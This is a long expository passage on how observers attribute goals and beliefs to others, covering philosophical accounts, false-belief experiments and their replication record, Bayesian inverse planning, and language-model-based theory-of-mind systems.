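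Godfrey-Smith supports his own answer by describing a moment from a 2003 conference. The audience was discussing the demanding forms of rationality that belief might require when the philosopher Frank Jackson remarked that some animals obviously have beliefs. Godfrey-Smith had the impression that many people then began to construe the same model in a less demanding way, rather than disagreeing or switching to a second meaning of "belief". This is one observer's impression, so it illustrates the proposal more than it supports it.

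Heidi Maibom had already used scientific models to explain folk psychology in 2003. She mainly wanted to explain how people can have ordinary knowledge of folk psychology when they can't state any of its general principles. This is less puzzling if they know a model rather than a set of generalisations. According to Godfrey-Smith, she drew on a tradition that explains how a model relates to the world in strict, formal terms, such as an exact match in structure. His own argument needs a looser notion of similarity, because the same model must be open to several construals. A model-based account of folk psychology therefore does not by itself imply that attributions lack definite truth conditions.

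Tom's and Leila's profiles each resemble Nora in some ways and differ from her in others, so resemblance alone also cannot account for Tom's mistake. There is an error only if somebody claims that the profile resembles Nora in a particular respect, and that claim is true or false. The proposal therefore moves the truth conditions from the model to the claim about the model. Godfrey-Smith can answer that such claims are often vague. Tom might mean only that what is going on with Nora is something like wanting a plate, which is arguably true of a person who wants a cup. This seems right for some passing thoughts. But if Tom would be surprised to see Nora take out a cup, he had apparently committed himself to more than that before anyone asked about her motive.

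Butterfill (2022), in *The Myth of Mindreading*, uses the word "model" in another sense, to mean the way the world would have to be for a tracking process to make no errors. The observer need not represent this model, which may be only implicit in how the process works. For example, a process that selects the same object whenever anyone approaches a particular cupboard would make no errors if that cupboard held only plates. If the cupboard also holds cups, the process will be wrong about Nora, even if the observer doesn't represent what the cupboard holds.

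Butterfill points out that an inaccurate model can still be useful. People seem to track moving objects as if throwing an object gave it a store of force, which is bad physics but works in many everyday situations. A creature can even track something without any model of it, as when it avoids poisons by their smell but has no notion of poison. Butterfill's definition thus allows an observer to make errors without representing a false proposition. Truth still has a role in the account, since the theorist who specifies the model describes a way the world could be.

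### Responding to a mind without attributing anything

The philosopher Daniel Hutto proposes, more radically, that basic social understanding consists in responding to other people's attitudes without representing or attributing any mental state or content. An infant who attends to what its mother is attending to would be responding to her attention in this way. Hutto's view relies on a distinction that Steiner draws between being directed at a target and having content. A state with content has conditions under which it is true, satisfied or accurate. Hutto holds that a state can be directed at something without having such conditions.

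On Hutto's view, infants can respond to what a person wants as well as to the person's behaviour. A frog detects flies by small dark patterns in its eye, but it needs flies, so it is reasonable to say that its response is directed at the flies. Similarly, an infant may use a person's movements to respond to what the person wants, because that is what matters to the infant. Suppose Nora is at the cupboard and wants something other than a plate. If a toddler pushes a plate towards her, Hutto would say that the toddler makes an error, because the response does not suit what Nora wants, but does so without representing anything falsely. If Tom says "Nora wants a plate", what he says is false, since Hutto accepts that people who take part in linguistic practices have thoughts with content.

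Lavelle objected in 2012 that this view cannot explain how flexible infants are. When a father reaches for a ball, an infant who wants the ball may grab it, while one who wants to help may push it towards him. It is hard to see how the infant could choose the right response to the father's attitude without being aware of that attitude. Hutto replies that the objection assumes the infant has to choose. Infants could be disposed from the start to respond to people's attitudes, and their past interactions and the present situation could make those responses more flexible. This is coherent, but Hutto leaves the details of the mechanism to other research on skilled action.

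Hutto and Erik Myin have also argued that biology cannot supply the kind of content that beliefs have. They are arguing against teleosemantics, which explains content by function. They accept that evolution can produce states that are reliably caused by natural features and that guide an animal's behaviour, but they deny that such a state therefore has the function of "saying that 'things stand thus and so'". If they are right, the functions of an infant's or animal's inner states could explain why the infant or animal responds badly to Nora, but not how it could be wrong about her in the way that a belief is wrong.

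Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, reply that Hutto and Myin conflate two requirements. The first is that a state can be true or false. The second is that it represents its object in a certain way, such as when Ava thinks of Venus as Hesperus and not as Phosphorus. Mann and Pain argue that teleosemantics meets the first and does not have to meet the second.

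Smoke is a sign of fire because the two tend to occur together, but the smoke is not false when there is no fire. Hutto and Myin think that such a correlation would not become content even if it had a function. Mann and Pain agree that correlation is not content, but say that Millikan's theory starts with a sender and a receiver that have developed together. The sender's job is to produce a signal when the receiver's response to it would be appropriate, and the state of affairs that makes the response appropriate is the signal's truth condition. When a shadow makes a frog snap as if at a fly, the signal is false, which explains why the frog goes hungry. A signal can also be true by accident, if a sender misfires just as a fly goes past.

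On this theory, a signal's function can give it truth conditions, but whether they concern the other agent's goal depends on what the observer's system has the function of doing with the signal. Suppose that a signal in Tom's brain leads him only to pull in his chair. That response is appropriate whether Nora wants a cup or a plate, as long as she is coming to the cupboard. The signal's truth condition would then seem to be that she is coming to the cupboard, and the signal is true. A tracking process that served only to avoid collisions would therefore not be wrong about which object she wants. If the signal also has the function of guiding Tom in handing people what they want, it works properly only if Nora wants a plate, and it is false because she wants a cup.

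In 1998, John Haugeland raised a related doubt about functions by imagining a bird species that avoids yellow butterflies because most poisonous ones are yellow. The birds also avoid a harmless kind with red and green stripes because it sets off the same detector. One bird can malfunction, but Haugeland denied that biology could show the whole species to be mistaken in treating the stripes as yellow. By the same reasoning, if every member of a species treated anyone at a cupboard as wanting a plate, none of them would be mistaken about Nora. Haugeland thought real representation requires a commitment to things behaving consistently, which shows in a readiness to test the same property in different ways. Mann and Pain answer that this commitment might itself have a function that comes from learning or culture, but they show only that Haugeland has not ruled this out.

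Mann and Pain explain cases like Ava's without making the way a person represents something part of the content. They describe Fred, who doesn't know that his neighbour Sam Clemens is the writer Mark Twain. Fred is hardly affected when he reads that Twain has died, but is upset when the grocer tells him that Clemens has. If the content of a belief is only its truth condition, he learned nothing new from the grocer. Following Millikan, they answer that Fred has two mental structures for the same man, and that his two beliefs use different structures but have the same content. Suppose that, before the death, an observer saw Fred setting out to visit his neighbour, thought he wanted to meet Mark Twain, and expected him to bring a book to be signed. On this view of content, the observer would be right about Fred's goal but probably wrong about the book. Tom's attribution, by contrast, is false,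 but his prediction is correct.

Mann and Pain also worry that part of the dispute is only about words. Both sides agree on how the frog's eye and tongue work together and that the system can fail at its function, but only one side calls the failure a false signal. The same could be said of the toddler who pushes a plate towards Nora. The dispute over the premise about reasoning is more substantive, because Hutto and Myin hold that true-or-false thoughts depend on social practices, while teleosemantics allows truth conditions in animals without such practices.

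### Measuring a goal state

On a view that Butterfill takes from Donald Davidson, Tom's attribution can be true or false even if Nora's goal state contains nothing like the sentence "I have a plate" or "I have a cup". People use numbers to distinguish temperatures, but the numbers have no effect on the room they describe. Similarly, sentences may serve to distinguish what people believe or want without having any counterpart in their heads. Robert Matthews has since developed this idea in detail.

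Temperature shows how the comparison works. A room at 20 degrees Celsius is at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Both numbers are correct, though neither is a physical part of the air. Only some features of the numbers reflect facts about temperature. The step from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 30 to 40, and this is also true in Fahrenheit, where the temperatures are 68, 86 and 104. But 40 is twice 20, while 104 is not twice 68, so the doubling in Celsius does not mean that a room at 40 degrees is twice as hot as one at 20.

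For goals, outcomes take the place of numbers. Let s be Nora's goal state and f(s) the outcome that an observer should assign to it. "Nora's goal is that p" is true if and only if f(s) = p. The assignment has to reflect how her state works. For example, she keeps looking when she sees the plates and stops when she finds a cup, and she would go to the cupboard by the window if the cups were there. Relations between outcomes should also correspond to relations between goal states. Getting a blue cup is a way of getting a cup, so whatever satisfies a goal of getting a blue cup would also satisfy a goal of getting a cup. The grammar of the sentence that names the outcome is more like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, because an observer can attribute the same goal in English or Japanese and the word order doesn't represent anything about Nora.

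On the measurement view, Tom's error is like a thermometer reading of 30 degrees in a room that is at 20. He has assigned the wrong outcome to her state, so his attribution is strictly false. It may still be useful for some purposes, just as the faulty thermometer may be good enough to show that nobody needs a coat.

The comparison is weak because physicists can state exactly which relations between temperatures the numbers have to preserve, but there is no agreed list of relations to preserve for goals and beliefs. Butterfill suggests that decision theory supplies part of such a list, because it defines preferences and degrees of confidence by their role in choice. He adds that this covers only a few of the things people attribute to one another. For example, decision theory leaves out what we ordinarily add when we say that someone knows something, rather than that they are confident of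 it.

Davidson drew a stronger conclusion, writing that beliefs "are true or false, but they represent nothing". The comparison with temperature does not establish this. Numbers can measure the temperature of a gas even though the gas has an inner structure of moving molecules, and outcomes could likewise measure goal states that represent something. The comparison shows only that the truth of an attribution does not settle whether the goal state represents anything. Ward's account of directive representation or a version of teleosemantics might still be right about Nora's goal state, but either would need support from how that state works, not just from the truth of "Nora wants a cup".

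Butterfill is mainly interested in how observers themselves think of mental states. The psychologist Josef Perner distinguished thinking of a mental state as relating a person to a situation from metarepresentation, which is thinking of it as relating the person to a representation of a situation. Butterfill offers the measurement view as an alternative model observers might use, and thinks experiments could test which model underlies a particular ability. Tom could relate Nora to an outcome, her having a plate, and be wrong about her, without thinking of anything in her head as a representation. Perner held that observers can usually manage without metarepresentation, but need it to understand why someone acts on a false belief.

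## What attributing a belief requires beyond attributing a goal

In 1983, Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published a story that became the standard test of whether children understand false beliefs. As Apperly, Devine and Butterfill (2026) retell it in *Mindreading as asynchronous coordination*, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out to play. While he is outside, his mother moves it to a green cupboard. When asked where Maxi will look for it when he comes back, most people over the age of four or five say the blue cupboard. Three-year-olds usually say the green one, where the chocolate is.

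Someone who answers correctly seems to attribute both a goal and a belief to Maxi. The statement "Maxi's goal is to get the chocolate" is true or false, but the goal state it describes is only satisfied or unsatisfied. The statement "Maxi believes that the chocolate is in the blue cupboard" is also true or false, and so is the belief it describes. The observer therefore has to distinguish the truth value of the statement from that of the belief.

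| Where the chocolate is | Where Maxi thinks it is | Is his belief true? | Is it true that he believes it is in the blue cupboard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue cupboard | blue cupboard | yes | yes |
| blue cupboard | green cupboard | no | no |
| green cupboard | blue cupboard | no | yes |
| green cupboard | green cupboard | yes | no |

In the story, the observer has to accept that Maxi believes the chocolate is in the blue cupboard, even though she believes it is not there. If she credited him only with beliefs she shared, she would predict, as three-year-olds do, that he will look in the green cupboard.

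An observer must also separate an agent's goal from its outcome. If Maxi's mother has eaten the chocolate, he will never get it, but getting it is still his goal. This seems easier than separating a belief from the facts. *Interacting Mindreaders* (Butterfill, 2012) describes an experiment by Hare and Tomasello in which chimpanzees had to work out which of two containers hid a reward. They had no trouble when another chimpanzee tried and failed to reach the right container, but they did not reliably succeed when a human pointed at it.

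One reason may be that an unachieved outcome does not conflict with anything the observer thinks. She can represent Maxi eating his chocolate as something that has not happened, and he agrees. But they disagree about where the chocolate is now, and she has to represent his answer as both accepted by him and wrong.

Louis Moses argued in 2001 that an unfulfilled intention always involves at least one false belief, so a child could not fully understand intentions before understanding beliefs. Butterfill replies that a person can fail through bad luck without having any relevant false belief. For example, a shopper who goes out for butter, unsure whether the shop has any, may find none without having believed anything false.

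### Metarepresentation and reasons

Perner argues that attributing a false belief requires metarepresentation because relating a person only to situations is not enough. If an observer relates Maxi to the real situation, with the chocolate in the green cupboard, she will wrongly expect him to go there. If she relates him to an imaginary situation, with the chocolate in the blue cupboard, that would also fit a boy who was pretending. On Perner's view, she has to think of Maxi as having a representation that is supposed to describe the real situation but describes it wrongly.

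Butterfill describes a difficulty he calls Perner's paradox. Ancient philosophers were deeply puzzled about how anyone could think something false, which suggests that they had no explicit understanding of misrepresentation. Yet they could surely have passed the false-belief test by saying where Maxi would look. So either people can pass the test without understanding misrepresentation, or they can understand misrepresentation without metarepresentation. Perner could answer that people often use a concept well and still are puzzled when they try to explain it, but this answer is harder to defend because his claim was about explicit understanding. On the measurement view, an observer could simply relate Maxi to a false proposition.

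With Johannes Roessler, Perner later proposed that young children explain actions without attributing mental states at all. A child makes sense of what Maxi does much as she decides what to do herself, by finding facts that count in favour of an action. Maxi needs his chocolate and it is in the green cupboard, so he has a reason to go there. Cognition and Culture's *Can teleology explain why very young children help a mistaken agent?* describes these as objective reasons, meaning the facts themselves and not the agent's representations of them. Perner and Roessler call this kind of explanation teleology. Like Gergely and Csibra's teleological stance, it relies on outcomes and the surrounding facts, but it treats those facts as the agent's reasons.

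Teleology explains why three-year-olds choose the green cupboard, since that is where Maxi has good reason to go. Older children can allow for Maxi's mistake by supposing that the chocolate is still in the blue cupboard, which would give him a reason to go there.

If so, children should answer questions about Maxi's belief in the same way as questions about what would be the case if nobody had moved the chocolate. Rafetseder, O'Brien and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 3- to 14-year-olds, reported in *Extended difficulties with counterfactuals persist in reasoning with false beliefs* (2021). The two kinds of answer correlated at 0.56 and 0.73, which means they shared about 31% and 53% of their variation. They might correlate only because both questions require a child to set aside what she knows. Rafetseder and colleagues therefore designed their task to produce a distinctive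 pattern of counterfactual reasoning, and found that pattern in the answers about beliefs too.

But a child who reasons this way must still choose the right supposition for each person. Supposing that the chocolate is in the blue cupboard gives the right prediction for Maxi and the wrong one for his mother, so something must connect that supposition with Maxi.

### Registrations

In *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, Butterfill and Apperly (2013) propose that an observer could track other people's false beliefs, within limits, by representing a simpler relation called registration rather than beliefs themselves. An agent registers an object at a place if the agent recently encountered it there and acts as if it is there. According to *Logistic Mixed Models to Investigate Implicit and Explicit Belief Tracking*, the registration lasts until the agent encounters the object somewhere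 else or finds that it has gone.

Maxi registers the pair ⟨chocolate, blue cupboard⟩. His mother moves the chocolate while he is outside, so the pair he registers stays the same. An observer who expects people to act as if objects are where they register them will expect Maxi to go to the blue cupboard. The observer has to keep track of where the chocolate is and where Maxi last encountered it, but she does not have to think of anything as false or mistaken, even though Maxi's registration no longer matches the facts.

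This simplicity has a predictable limit. Low and Watts (2013), in *Attributing False Beliefs About Object Identity Reveals a Signature Blind Spot*, illustrate it with Lois Lane, who does not know that Superman is Clark Kent. Like Ava with her two names for Venus, she can believe that Superman is in the sky without believing that Clark Kent is. But ⟨Superman, sky⟩ and ⟨Clark Kent, sky⟩ are the same pair, because both contain the same man and place. An observer who tracks only registrations could not understand why Lois keeps looking for Clark Kent after seeing Superman.

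Apperly and Butterfill suggested that people have two systems for mindreading. A fast, inflexible one tracks registrations in both infants and adults, and a slower, flexible one develops from about age four and represents beliefs. If this is right, even adults should make mistakes about identity in their quick responses, though they answer correctly when they have time to think.

### Tests of the identity limit

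Low and Watts tested this prediction with films of a man behind a screen that had two windows, each with a box beside it. In one version, the man had shown that he preferred blue objects. A toy dog, blue on one side and red on the other, travelled from the left box to the right one with its blue side facing him. There it turned round several times, visible only to the participants, and then returned to the left box with its red side facing him. He therefore had reason to think that a blue dog was still in the right box. The windows lit up, and Low and Watts recorded where participants looked first during the next 1.75 seconds, then asked them which box the man would look in. In a separate test of false beliefs about location, a puppet moved a ball from one box to the other while a woman had her back turned.

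| Correct responses | 3-year-olds (16) | 4-year-olds (16) | Adults (20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location, first look | 94% | 100% | 90% |
| Location, spoken answer | 31% | 75% | 100% |
| Identity, first look | 6% | 6% | 25% |
| Identity, spoken answer | 13% | 56% | 95% |

Nearly all the adults said that the man would reach into the empty box, but three-quarters of them first looked at the other box. Low and Watts argue that poor self-control cannot explain this, because adults have good self-control and gave the right answers aloud. However, the two tests differ in more than the kind of belief. Only the identity test requires participants to work out which colour the man can see from the other side of a turning toy. They may have needed more than 1.75 seconds to work this out, even if the fast system can represent how an object looks to someone.

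Other studies have given mixed results. In 2009, Scott and Baillargeon reported that 18-month-olds could attribute a false belief about which of two toy penguins an agent was facing. Critics replied that the infants might have reasoned about types of penguin without considering the identity of a particular object. Butterfill and Apperly cite two later studies, one of 3-year-olds and one of adults, in which eye movements reflected an agent's false belief about whether an object existed but not a false belief about its identity. In 2017, Fizke and colleagues found that toddlers did not take false beliefs about identity into account when helping someone, but the researchers acknowledged that the task might have overloaded the toddlers' memory and attention.

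The clearest evidence against the limit comes from *Seeing the World From Others' Perspective*. In one of its experiments, another person's belief about an object's identity affected how long 14-month-olds searched in a box, but only if the infants themselves understood that the object had two identities. Infants may therefore have failed other experiments because they did not understand the object, not because they could not understand the other person.

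Butterfill and Apperly designed their own identity test in 2013, but the first published version of it appeared in *False belief attribution in toddlers* (Grazzani, Conte and Datteri, 2026). Fifty toddlers aged 20 to 24 months watched films of a woman and a puppet that was a wolf on one side and a granny on the other. The woman saw the wolf first and then the granny. Half the toddlers saw her watch the puppet turn round, and the other half saw it turn while she was out of the room. In both films the puppet then left, and she reached behind a panel and asked, "Where is the wolf?"

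Her search makes sense only if she thinks there are two puppets. When she had seen the puppet turn, toddlers who understood this should have looked longer at the area where her hand was searching. Instead, they looked there for an average of 1.9 seconds when she had seen it turn and 2.6 seconds when she had not, though the difference was not significant. The result is consistent with a system that tracks only registrations, but also with toddlers being unable to follow the film. A similar test about location might have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Grazzani and colleagues did not include one.

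### The replication record

Evidence that infants track false beliefs has weakened since these debates began. Early studies suggested that they do. In 2005, Onishi and Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when a person's search did not match her false belief. In 2007, Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that 2-year-olds looked ahead to the place where an agent falsely believed a ball was, although the analysis included only 20 children.

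Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated the 2007 experiment with 160 two-year-olds in Copenhagen and Budapest. Two of the original researchers took part, and the films were almost the same. After exclusions for inattention and other problems, 90 children remained, and only 49 of them looked ahead to the correct window in a practice trial where the agent had no false belief. Of those 49, only 22 looked to the correct side in the false-belief trial, which is not significantly different from chance (p = 0.568). The researchers conclude that the method does not reliably get two-year-olds to predict actions, so it cannot show whether they understand beliefs.

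This also matters for Low and Watts, who used the same design to test location. Their participants did very well, but all of them were older than those in the replication. Kampis and colleagues cite other failures to replicate the original finding, including some with adults. If the high location scores do not replicate, the contrast with identity will be much less convincing, however low the identity scores are.

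The ManyBabies project has tested some of these abilities on a larger scale. Its second study, *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (2025), tested whether people's eye movements distinguish an agent who knows where something is from one who does not, which is simpler than tracking a false belief. The 703 adults clearly distinguished knowledge from ignorance. The 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, did not show the predicted difference, although toddlers in pilot studies had anticipated where an agent's goal would lead her. This is consistent with goals being easier to track than knowledge, but the test may also have failed to detect an ability the toddlers had.

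In *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) report that the project's third and fourth studies, on other topics, also had null results or results opposite to the predictions. They add that researchers cannot learn from larger samples whether a longer look means surprise, interest or confusion.

Studies in which children act also have problems. In 2009, Buttelmann and colleagues reported that 18-month-olds helped a man differently depending on whether he had seen someone move a toy. Priewasser and colleagues later explained this by teleology, without attributing an understanding of beliefs to the toddlers. *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* describes an earlier study in which children could move a mat to the box where they expected an agent to go. More children showed the pattern expected from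 belief understanding than the reverse pattern, but 24 of the 47 moved the mat to the full box whether the agent's belief was true or false. The children who succeeded may only have followed a rule connecting seeing with knowing.

The evidence from spoken answers is much firmer. According to Apperly and colleagues, children's scores on sets of false-belief tasks are consistent when researchers repeat the tests, and predict later social adjustment. But these tests involve only children who can talk, so they do not show what younger children represent.

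### How a false belief can hide a goal

So far the belief has come after the goal, because Maxi's belief matters only once the observer knows that he wants his chocolate. Butterfill and Apperly show that an observer may also need to track a belief in order to identify a goal. In their example, Ayesha wants some chocolate. She thinks it is behind a red screen, but it is behind a green one. Suppose an observer uses the prediction-and-weakening loop and ignores what Ayesha thinks:

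1. The observer represents getting the chocolate, which is in fact Ayesha's goal.
2. The observer's motor system plans a reach to where the chocolate really is, behind the green screen.
3. Ayesha reaches behind the red screen.
4. The prediction fails, so the representation of getting the chocolate weakens.

The observer rejects the right goal because Ayesha made a mistake. If a toy car happens to be behind the red screen, the observer may decide that the car is her goal instead.

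A registration could prevent this. If the observer has recorded that Ayesha registers ⟨chocolate, red screen⟩, the planning process can work out a reach to the red screen, and the prediction succeeds. Butterfill and Apperly offer this as a conjecture. They note that people can use motor planning to imagine actions in surroundings other than their own, so motor planning might also be able to use surroundings as another person registers them.

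*Mindreading by body* reports two experiments with adults that support a link between tracking beliefs and planning movements. Participants shifted their balance towards a box that an agent falsely believed contained an object, but not reliably when the agent was tied up. If they had been tracking only the agent's belief, it should not have mattered whether the agent could act on it.

The registration leaves the chocolate as a possible goal, but it does not show that Ayesha wants it. She might reach to the red screen because she wants the chocolate and is wrong about where it is, or because she wants the toy car and has made no mistake. In *Interacting Mindreaders*, Butterfill describes beliefs and goals as constraining each other in this way. The observer can often avoid circular reasoning because she may have seen, before Ayesha reached for anything, where Ayesha last encountered the chocolate.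 If Ayesha has also chosen chocolate over toy cars before, the "prefers" relation would favour the chocolate.

Even then, the identity limit could lead an observer to attribute the wrong goal. Suppose the chocolate is behind the red screen, but from her side Ayesha mistakes it for a bar of soap. If she reaches for it to wash her hands, an observer who tracks only registrations may conclude that she is after chocolate, because the soap she thinks she sees and the chocolate are the same object in the same place.

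### From having the concept of belief to using it

An observer who understands what beliefs are must still work out which belief to attribute. Apperly and colleagues argue that research on mindreading has concentrated on competence (which concepts people have and when they acquire them) and neglected performance (how people use those concepts to reach a particular answer). Even Maxi's story has only one correct answer because of how it is told. In another telling, he might know that his mother likes to keep food in the green cupboard, or he might have agreed with her that she would move it.

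No limited set of observations could rule out every alternative belief. Maxi might believe, for example, that the chocolate is in the blue cupboard every day except Thursdays. People are also not fully rational, so when someone's choices conflict, an observer has to decide which ones to treat as mistakes. Apperly and colleagues propose that observers think of a few plausible mental states and select the most appropriate one, using assumptions they have come to share with others through past interaction. They conclude that a successful attribution must be accurate and must also be one that other people, including the person in question, would recognise as plausible and appropriate.

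Differences between people give some support to the emphasis on performance. Devine's 2021 meta-analysis of 76 longitudinal studies found a correlation of 0.40 between children's earlier and later mindreading scores. If all children end up with the same basic concepts, those concepts cannot explain lasting differences in how well people use them. Context also matters. In a 2024 study by Yeung, 20% of young adults who saw a picture of a man with his daughter judged that he was worried about news he was about to give her. The figure was 80% in a group who read that he had invited her out to tell her he was divorcing her mother.

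In a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues, 2,612 adolescents and adults interpreted stories that young adults had written about situations that were meaningful to them. Participants did better when they were similar to the writer, although similarity mattered least for those with the best scores. The writers decided which interpretations were correct, so an answer that most participants found plausible could still be wrong. Apperly and colleagues can accept this, because they deny only that accuracy is enough for success. If Maxi has guessed that his mother moved the chocolate, everyone who hears the story may still wrongly agree that he thinks it is in the blue cupboard.

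## Computing another agent's goal from its behaviour

An observer who has thought of several possible goals for an agent can give each one a probability and revise the probabilities as the agent acts. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum worked this idea out mathematically in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (2005) and tested it at length in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009). In inverse planning, the observer assumes that the agent starts with a goal and plans how to reach it, then reasons backwards from the agent's actions to the goal.

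### Bayes' rule applied to goals

The calculation uses Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is how probable the observer finds a goal before the agent moves, and P(actions | goal) is how probable the observed actions would be if the agent had that goal. The observer multiplies the two for each candidate goal, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose Ruth gets up from her desk, and an observer thinks she is equally likely to want tea or a book. The probability that she turns left at the first corner is 0.9 if she wants tea and 0.2 if she wants a book. She turns left. Multiplying by the prior probability of 0.5 gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for tea and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for a book, so the probability that she wants tea is now 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. The table shows the rest of her walk, with the same probabilities at every corner.

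| | Tea | Book |
|---|---|---|
| Before she moves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one left turn | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| After two left turns | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| After two left turns and a right turn | 0.72 | 0.28 |

The later rows depend on the turns being independent once the goal is given. If a locked door at the second corner forced everyone to go left, the second turn would not be evidence of what Ruth wanted, and the probability of tea should stay at 0.82.

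Baker and colleagues obtain P(actions | goal) from a model of a planner who usually, but not always, takes the most efficient route. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(βV), where V is the value of the action for reaching the goal (here, minus the length of the remaining walk) and β is how reliably the agent picks the best option. If β is 2 and turning left makes the walk to the kettle 1.1 metres shorter than turning right, the probability that Ruth turns left, given that her goal is the kettle, is 1/(1 + e^−2.2), or about 0.9. If β is 0, she is equally likely to turn either way whatever her goal is, so her turns provide no evidence about it.

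In the simplest version of the model, a goal is a state of the surroundings that the agent tries to reach, and the agent knows what the surroundings are like. Baker and colleagues based this version on Gergely and Csibra's teleological stance, so it does not include the agent's beliefs.

### What the 0.82 is a probability of

The 0.82 is the probability that Ruth's goal is to make tea, given the observer's assumptions. The probability that she will make tea is lower. If people who set out to make tea succeed seven times in ten, and people who go for a book never make any, that probability is 0.82 × 0.7, or about 0.57. If the observer knows that the kettle is broken and Ruth doesn't, the probability that she will make tea is zero, but the probability that her goal is to make tea is still 0.82. The hypothesis about her goal can be true even if she makes no tea, just as the detective's guess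 of butter was true when the shopper came home with margarine.

The uncertainty is the observer's, and Ruth herself may be quite certain what she wants. If she wanted a book all along, the hypothesis that she wanted tea is false, but the probability of 0.82 that the observer gave it is not false in the same way. It may have been the right probability for someone who had seen only one left turn. One way to check such probabilities is to collect many cases in which the observer gave a goal a probability of 0.82 and see whether the agent had that goal in about 82% of them.

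A brain or a machine could apply Bayes' rule using two quantities that rise and fall, one connected to predictions about the kitchen and the other to predictions about the study, without specifying what they are probabilities of. This possibility weakens the apparent support that Bayes' rule gives to the claim that observers need truth conditions. The rule appears to support that claim because it divides a total probability of 1 among hypotheses of which exactly one is supposed to be true.

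An observer may also stop tracking the probabilities once one goal is much more probable than the others. The program in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning* (2026) drops any goal hypothesis whose probability falls below 0.1. After Ruth's second left turn, this rule would remove the hypothesis that she wants a book, leaving tea with a probability of 1. Her right turn at the third corner could not restore that hypothesis, so the observer would remain certain that she wants tea instead of lowering the probability to 0.72. The observer's state would then work much like a plain belief that she wants tea, and it would be wrong if she wanted a book.

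### How closely the calculation matches human judgement

Baker and colleagues tested their account on 16 people who watched a dot, described as an alien, move through a simple maze with three marked goals. The film stopped before the dot reached any of them, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged which goal the alien "had in mind" at an earlier point along it. Baker and colleagues compared these ratings with three versions of inverse planning and with a simple rule that the goal is probably whatever the dot has just moved towards.

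| Model | Correlation with ratings during the path | Correlation with ratings afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| A fixed goal with a possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The simple rule did nearly as well as the best version of inverse planning, because on most paths the latest movement and the whole path suggest the same goal. Their predictions differed when the dot went round a wall with a gap in it. Going through the gap would have been the quickest way to goal B, so people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the dot's latest movements were equally consistent with both. Under the simple rule, the two goals were about equally likely.

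These correlations measure how closely the model agrees with people's judgements, and people can be wrong about the agent. Baker and colleagues drew each path towards a single goal, but on some paths to B, participants first favoured A and then switched to B, and the best model also inferred a change of goal. If the dot's goal is whatever the person who drew the path intended, both the participants and the model attributed the wrong goal to it for part of the time.

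Shah, Saeed and colleagues (2026) extend the method from dots to agents with bodies in *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans*. Their model, GenEA, simulates an agent that uses two hands to move blocks that have weight and can fall. Pulling out one block may drop another into the right place, so the most efficient first move is not always obvious. Sixty people either saw an agent's first move and chose which of two final arrangements it was aiming for, or saw the final arrangement and chose between two first moves. Their preferences correlated with GenEA's predictions at 0.88. A version of GenEA without gravity matched people's preferences significantly less well, as did ChatGPT 5.0, which newer systems have since overtaken. People also tended to take longer when GenEA gave the two options similar probabilities.

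Shah and colleagues say that GenEA describes the problem people solve when they interpret an action, but they leave open what steps the mind takes to solve it. Therefore, even if GenEA closely matches human judgements, observers might never form the thought "the agent's goal is to build this tower".

### Language models that supply the candidates

In all these experiments, the researchers decided which goals were possible. Outside the laboratory, Ruth might have got up to let the cat out. Tea and the book would then both be wrong, even though their probabilities add up to 1. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) makes the same criticism of standard tests, which don't require the observer to think of the alternatives. It proposes that a language model can do this by suggesting a small set of alternatives that suit the situation, which also reduces the computation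 needed.

*Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model to propose what an agent might prefer and then, in separate calls, to estimate how likely each action would be if each proposal were true. The system uses these estimates to update the probabilities of the proposals. In *AutoToM* (2025), the system also chooses the structure of its model of the agent, such as which mental states to include and which moments matter. If the first version leaves the answer too uncertain, the system revises it and tries again.

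A robot can use its estimate of a person's goal to choose its own actions. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a task in which a person and a robot build something together, but each sees the target from a different side. For each target the person might have in mind, a language model generates the actions that person would plausibly take, and the robot's system compares them with what the person has done. The system passes the resulting probabilities to a separate planner, which decides what the robot should do, and to a module that handles conversation.

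Adding inverse planning to a language model does not always improve its accuracy. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (2026) reports that AutoToM, which adds inverse planning to a language model, identified characters' beliefs in one set of stories with 98.5% accuracy when it used Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 95% for that model alone. With the smaller Qwen3-32B, AutoToM's accuracy was 74%, compared with 81% for the model alone.

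Carrying out the Bayesian step separately ensures that the answer follows from the likelihoods. Suppose a language model assigns a left turn a probability of 0.9 if the goal is tea and 0.2 if it is a book, and rates the two goals equally likely beforehand. If it still rates them equally likely after a left turn, its answers are inconsistent. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a test of this kind of consistency, which the older OpenAI model failed.

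### Copying, inferring rewards and predicting

A machine can also learn from someone's behaviour without calculating the probability of a goal. In imitation learning, a program learns from examples what a person does in each situation and then does the same. If Ruth always turns left when she leaves her desk, the program will turn left too, even after someone has moved the kettle to a room on the right. It may then fail to get tea, but it has not made a mistake about Ruth's goal, because nothing in it needs to represent one.

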